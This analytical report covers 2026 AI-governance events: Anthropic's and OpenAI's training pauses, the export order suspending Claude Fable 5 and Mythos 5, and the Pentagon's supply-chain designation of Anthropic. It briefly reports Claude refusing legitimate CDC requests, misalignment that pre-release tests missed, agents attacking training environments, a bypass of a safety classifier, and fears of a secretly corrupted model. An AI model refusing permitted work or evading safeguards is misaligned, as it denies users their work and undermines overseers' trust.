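Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. Although the headline uses the word "Halts", Anthropic may have started the run late rather than interrupted it. Protecting the weights also helps Anthropic keep the ability to withdraw the model later.

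Pauses like these depend on a developer noticing a problem. Anthropic later analysed the cybersecurity incidents and acknowledged that its tests before release had not revealed such serious misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended). It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says the most worrying kinds are still hard to find before release.

### What the pauses cost and where the compute went

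A developer that stops a training run can use the chips for other work. OpenAI used a "vast" amount of compute on the agents that attacked its own training environments, according to Business Standard. It also moved safety research to its more secure systems first, so that it could resume before other research. Neither company has published how many chips it freed or how it divided them. OpenAI may also have used some of the freed chips to serve customers, particularly when it was launching two new models.

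A supplier loses nothing from such a pause, because the developer still pays for the chips and often still uses them. The developer mainly loses time, and the direct expense is modest even if every research chip sits idle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude, or about $33 million a day. At that rate, eleven idle days would waste about $360 million, less than 0.3 percent of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. A month would waste about $1 billion. OpenAI's contracts are not public, and its costs may be quite different.

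These pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop part of its training for a few weeks without serious harm to its business. They don't show that it could withstand a long pause, which would give rivals time to overtake it, or a complete halt, which would end the sales that funded it in 2026. The developers chose when to stop, so we see only the pauses they thought they could withstand. We don't know how often they decided against a pause because it would hurt their business too much.

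The pauses did not mean that OpenAI expected to need less compute. The OpenAI newsletter issue that covered the August pause also announced that the company had joined an AI infrastructure project in Ohio of roughly eight gigawatts, more than the capacity Anthropic gets from Amazon under its $110 billion contract. OpenAI will presumably have to pay for its share whether or not it pauses again.

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February

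Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, once committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. This promise went further than the temporary measures Anthropic took in 2026. The company removed it in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

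Anthropic had hoped that other developers would follow its example and that governments would turn the idea into law. OpenAI and Google published similar policies, but neither promised to stop training, and the US government favoured less regulation. This account comes from gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a critical blog post that still calls the reasoning pragmatic. If only the most careful developer stops, its customers can move to less careful ones that keep training, leaving it with less money for safety research and less influence on the industry.

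Critics reply, with good reason, that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic will rarely have a comfortable lead in a close race, so the exception could cover most of the situations people wanted the promise for. Its competitors can make the same argument, in which case none of them would pause first. The new policy also relies partly on published safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as commitments, so outsiders can criticise the company for missing a goal but can no longer say it is obliged to stop.

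Anthropic still paused after dropping the promise, but it chose the scope and length of each pause itself. It distinguishes putting safety ahead of speed within one company from slowing the whole industry, and supports a lawful and verifiable way to slow the industry "as soon as possible". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will take further steps only together with its competitors.

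The reasons reported for the February change concern competitors and governments, not suppliers. The timing also suggests that compute contracts weren't the main cause. Anthropic gave up the promise before it took on most of its obligations to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, then paused training in the summer, when it owed far more. If contracts were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite. However, it was probably already negotiating some of these contracts in February, and it had large non-cancellable commitments from the year before.

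In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its compute contracts also discourage pausing, because minimum payments would still be due. A proposal for all the leading developers to pause at once would help show which pressure matters more, since none of them would fall behind the others but they would all still owe their minimum payments. If they refused a joint pause, their contracts would be a much more likely explanation.

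## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were voluntary, but Anthropic also withdrew two models because of a government order. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about ten that night, customers could no longer use either model. The letter relied on export controls, which require a government licence before goods, technology or access to them can go to foreign places or persons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

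### The launch and Amazon's warning

In April, Anthropic had released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The first twelve partners were American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government later approved a list of 111 more organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. Officials could therefore already restrict who used a model by asking Anthropic, weeks before the order.

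On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. AWS (2026) announced that Mythos 5, without those classifiers, would go only to the small group that already had Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A source close to the company said officials knew the launch date and did not object.

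Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 after its launch and found a way past one of its safeguards against cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two men spoke that day. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may want its role to look accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

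Amazon is one of Anthropic's main compute providers, but its researchers apparently found the flaw by using the released model, not through Amazon's servers. Another customer with similar expertise could have done the same. Amazon's position mattered more in getting the government's attention. Its chief executive spoke to the White House and the Treasury on the same day, and few other customers have that access. White House adviser David Sacks, without naming Amazon, described the informant as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government.

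As an investor in Anthropic and a seller of Claude, Amazon also had financial reasons to keep quiet. Its warning is evidence that a supplier with a stake in a developer will not always protect that developer. But a supplier loses far less by reporting a flaw than by refusing to serve a customer, and Jassy may have expected Anthropic to repair the flaw while the model stayed on sale. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he foresaw the export controls. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too, although Amazon also competes with Anthropic.

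The government has played down Amazon's role. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the call prompted the evaluation, in which case officials had about a day to carry it out.

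### The letter and the shutdown

Accounts conflict about the morning of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to repair the flaw or withdraw the model, and that officials then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Business Recorder.

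The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the letter as quoted in a Bloomberg article republished by News Times (2026). Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

The order barred only people who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

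Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A French engineer working in Boston would look the same to Anthropic as an American colleague in the same office. Business customers add to the difficulty because many of their requests come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's internal tools might pass on requests from foreign employees or contractors without anyone noticing.

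If Anthropic had already checked the nationality of each user, Americans could perhaps have kept access. The know-your-customer proposals described earlier mostly concern companies that rent chips, but the June order is one reason to consider extending such checks to users of models. The checks would let a government exclude particular people without cutting off everyone else, though users would lose some privacy.

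Customers who bought Claude through a cloud company lost Fable 5 too. At 9:26 pm, about four hours after the letter arrived, Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its programming assistant, Copilot, the same day, following Anthropic's announcement.

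| Where customers used Fable 5 | When access ended (Eastern time) | On whose instruction | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | By about 10 pm on 12 June | Anthropic's, to comply with the order | 1 July |
| Amazon Web Services | Notice at 9:26 pm on 12 June | Anthropic's | By 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | GitHub's, following Anthropic's announcement | Not reported |
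| Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Not reported | Not reported | Promised for "as quickly as possible" after 30 June |

None of the published accounts mentions a compute provider cutting off Anthropic's access to chips. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and AWS told customers in its notice that they could keep using them. Amazon gave the government information and later removed two models from its marketplace at Anthropic's request, but apparently never refused to supply compute.

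### Why it took only hours

The models went offline within five hours of the letter because one company controlled them and one government had authority over that company. Anthropic had not published the weights, so nobody else could lawfully keep the models running without its permission. Customers could buy Fable 5 through several cloud marketplaces, but each depended on that permission. In the terms used earlier, the sellers were in parallel and Anthropic was in series with all of them, so a fourth or fifth cloud company would not have kept the model available.

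The letter would have achieved little against a model with open weights. Anthropic complied, so we don't know what would have happened if it had refused. The government might have turned to the cloud companies, and the case would then have tested whether they would disconnect a large customer.

The withdrawal was unusually easy for two reasons. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it, and most could return to Opus 4.8 or another older model. Anthropic also lost only its newest products, and it still made an operating profit that quarter. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would disrupt far more people, and a government might hesitate longer before ordering it.

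Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for software that automatically adopted the latest Claude model, and to check whether any vendor was still sending requests to a suspended one. It also warned that switching to another model might require new internal safety or legal reviews.

Users outside the United States lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in. Jimmy Goodrich, an expert quoted by Business Recorder, called the order "not well thought-out". He and several other supporters of export controls on advanced AI were puzzled that it affected allies as well as adversaries. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate attack on them, because it may have reflected a real security concern. That is a fair point, but European customers would have lost the models whatever the motive.

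### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend to meet officials. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June but continued in some form, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100.

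The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, so the model with fewer safeguards returned before the one that Anthropic considered safe enough for the public. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model. They could review a list of 100 organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, but not a list of Fable's users. Exempting Anthropic's own foreign employees also resolved a concern that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had raised in June, that banning their access could keep the company's researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

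On 30 June Lutnick removed the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found it working on Amazon's marketplace the same day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

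Anthropic had also trained a new classifier for the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic's other promises may last longer than the new classifier. It said it would give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant flaws, and set aside "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Officials had complained about one model, but these commitments gave them a say in how Anthropic prepares later ones. Several of the commitments built on existing cooperation, so the order probably strengthened an arrangement Anthropic was already willing to accept.

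### The dispute over the danger

Officials believed that the flaw could give attackers abilities that only Mythos-class models had. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". One official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in the safeguards was more serious in Fable 5 than it would have been in a weaker model.

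Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and had led to nothing harmful. It later repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

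Anthropic chose both the tests and the outside expert, and it had a lot of money at stake. But a competitor could easily repeat the comparison, so misreporting it would be risky. If the comparison is right, the specific results in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. It doesn't show whether someone could have developed the same technique into something worse. Officials may have worried about that, but they did not publish the evidence behind the order.

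The Commerce Department's testers seem to have ended up close to Anthropic's position. Anthropic says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the flaw justified a worldwide shutdown. But the researchers reached that judgement after more than two weeks of work with Anthropic, and officials did not have it on 12 June.

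The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a safe model. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think this is impossible with current methods, and Anthropic had said so when it launched Fable 5. The government eventually accepted a classifier that nearly always stops one known technique. Anthropic argued on 12 June that recalling models over flaws of this kind would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

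After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a flaw by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparisons are correct. The scale could help a government decide when to act, but every company drafting it sells AI models, so a regulator would be wise to set the threshold for action itself.

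Some observers suspected that the motive was political, because Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection between the order and the court dispute. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all of them against one standard. Answers to those questions might have settled whether the motive was political.

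Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to do so when independent testing showed unacceptable risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate those dangers. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Anthropic asked in its statement of 12 June for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

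### Whether access to a model is an export

American export rules cover information as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a single company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of export. It has often used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Anthropic letter was new because it applied this method to a model and to foreigners from every country.

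Lawyers disagree most about whether using a model counts as receiving it. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, issued by the Bureau in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

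Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might claim to control:

- *The weights* fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- *Dangerous answers* might count as technology if they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers more easily than blocking every conversation.
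- *Any use of the model* is the broadest claim and has the weakest support. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too poor for anything narrower to work.

The government could defend the broadest claim by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a large number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. On this argument, using a model is a slow way of copying it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because the rules don't normally treat the possibility of copying something as handing it over. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving a foreigner the finished program is not a deemed export.

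The letter's two legal grounds raise further problems. One was a rule on exports that might help the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to restrict people of every foreign nationality. The other was a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law requires consultation and public notice, and the four House members asked whether the department had met those requirements. Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the letter did not need one.

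The day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the government had at least a plausible case. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the constitutional protection of free speech, because courts have sometimes treated published computer code as speech.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule while they were in force.

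These legal doubts did not delay the shutdown. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue afterwards, so even a questionable order can stop a model for several weeks. The order may not last longer than that if customers or the developer persuade a judge to suspend it. In a real emergency, a few weeks might be enough to repair the model or pass a proper rule.

The letter worked quickly partly because the government skipped steps that might have exposed a mistake. It held no hearing, published no criteria and did not formally consult other departments. The think tank CEPA objected that the government had reviewed the model before launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. Mayer Brown suggests the Bureau could instead publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so every developer would know in advance whether its model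 was covered. The Bureau could still act within hours when a model crossed the threshold.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its next models, GPT-5.6, but gave them only to a small group of partners. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release to government-approved organisations. OpenAI shared the names of its partners with the government. It called the arrangement a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

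No reported order obliged OpenAI to agree. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. But two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the government had shown what could happen to a company that turned down a request. "Companies will not screw with the White House", one person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios, calling the result "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI may also have had security reasons for starting with a small group, so we can't tell how much of its decision was due to fear of an order.

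This kind of influence requires little of a government, and it can work before a model has any users. It also leaves less of a record than a formal order. Anthropic's customers could sue over the June letter, but a court has little to examine when a company agrees to a request. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

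## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, penalising the company for limits that officials thought were too strict. The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had never before used it against an American company. In June the government also restricted two Anthropic models because officials thought their safeguards were too weak.

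A supply-chain risk designation puts pressure on a company through its customers and partners, without ordering the company itself to do anything. The government tells the Pentagon's buyers and contractors to keep the company's products out of certain work, and a contractor that relies on those products must replace them or give up the work.

### What the law was made for

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act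 of 2018, defines the risk more loosely.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Covered information-technology products |
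| Which court heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

Under the 2010 law, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain to Congress which milder measures he considered. The company gets no hearing beforehand. Lin presumed that Congress left out a hearing because most adversaries are foreign and have no constitutional right to one.

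Even if the designation is valid, the 2010 law only lets the Secretary exclude the designated supplier, according to Just Security. The exclusion covers technology that goes into national security systems, including through subcontractors, but the regulations exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. A contractor barred from using Claude in a missile's software could therefore presumably still use it for accounting.

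### The dispute over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Until shortly before the designation, it supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

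Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible.

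In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If both sides meant what they said, the two limits would have prevented little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The dispute was mostly about who should decide. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions if officials called the company in real time. A military would understandably not want to call a supplier during an operation.

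On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

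The next afternoon President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, Anthropic received it on 4 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

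### What officials announced and what the law allowed

Hegseth's post went much further than the designation that followed it.

| Measure | What it required | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post | All military contractors end all business with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute allowed this |
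| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic excluded from purchases for national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, with a request for rehearing pending |

The difference matters most for Anthropic's supply of compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the military. "Any commercial activity" would include renting chips to Anthropic, investing in it and reselling Claude. Taken literally, Hegseth's words required all three to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

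Anthropic has several compute providers, so it can survive the loss of one. But as the earlier calculation showed, this does not protect it from a single order that binds them all. If every military contractor had obeyed Hegseth's post, Anthropic would have lost most of the chips it used to train and serve its models, much as American restrictions once cut the Chinese manufacturer ZTE off from its suppliers. Every Claude model might have gone offline, including for hospitals and software firms, although nobody had claimed that Claude was unsafe for them.

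The formal designations had no such effect, because they concern what the government buys. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, Anthropic is the customer and the Pentagon receives nothing. Mayer Brown (2026) noted that Hegseth's formal notice applied only to Pentagon purchases under particular regulations, though it covered all of Anthropic's products, not just Claude. Anthropic had argued from the start that the law could not reach its customers' non-federal work, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

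In court, the government asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant the ban in his post, since he had no authority to order it. But he never withdrew the post. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer refused to accept an injunction against the ban and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly giving future work to companies that had obeyed. A contractor might therefore reasonably comply even though the order had no legal force.

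More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and many defence contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trump's post covered that agency too, although it has nothing to do with weapons. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

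The District Court for the Northern District of California recorded these reactions but did not describe any cloud company withdrawing compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft deepened their ties with Anthropic. The minimum-spend commitments in their contracts with Anthropic all start after Hegseth's post. Amazon kept selling new Claude models, and Google's parent company and Microsoft bought shares when Anthropic listed. SpaceX, which launches satellites for the military, began renting computing capacity to Anthropic in May.

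These decisions are weak evidence of how the companies would have behaved under a lasting ban. On 26 March Lin suspended the government's measures, effective a week later, so Hegseth's demand was in force for less than five weeks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could wait because they had large sums at stake in Anthropic and good reason to expect that a court would reject the demand. A company that sold mainly to the Pentagon and used Claude only for convenience had much less reason to wait.

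The designation under the 2018 act has barred contractors, including the cloud companies, from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon since March. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September let that ban continue. The cloud companies may still sell Claude to other customers and rent compute to Anthropic. The ruling also doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explained.

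### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Lin decided the case in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misapplied the 2010 law. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

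The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that once it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot monitor, alter or shut down that model. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before it replaces the old one. The two limits on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. If a Claude model on a classified network turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could therefore ask the Pentagon to stop using it but could not withdraw it.

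The government later dropped the claim about interference during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of its model, and that the tests might miss this because nobody can fully inspect how a large model works. Lin accepted that models are opaque, but this is true of every developer's models. The only thing particular to Anthropic was the government's stated distrust of the company, which Michael had based largely on Anthropic's statements to the press.

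The government's other actions also made its alarm hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Lin concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

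The remedy in Lin's ruling seems proportionate mainly because it left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude if it disliked Anthropic's terms. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that this is not enough. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to insist on different terms, or to choose another supplier, before a system becomes essential, but a much weaker reason to tell other companies to stop dealing with the supplier.

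### The opposite result in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1.

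Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the 2018 act's looser definition. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and this manipulates how Claude works.
3. Manipulation needs no bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions make no difference.
4. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use training to stop Claude from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract.

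The argument is more plausible than the one in Michael's original memo because it does not depend on Anthropic having secret access. A developer decides what its next model will refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that the model rejected some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority counted such refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved them.

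Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported her view that the act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. An open restriction differs from sabotage because a buyer can read the terms, test the model and decline the contract, but can do none of this about a hidden flaw.

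The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, because only the 2010 law requires an adversary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out this distinction, and the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, while the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in a case about the same events.

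On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

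The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Pressure against a developer's own limits

The proposals for controlling AI through suppliers mostly assume a government that wants more caution than the developer does. In this case, the government used Anthropic's business partners to press it for less caution. A threat to end contracts works the same way for either purpose, so the Pentagon could also refuse to buy from any developer that skipped an independent safety test. Its contractors would then have a reason to demand the test too.

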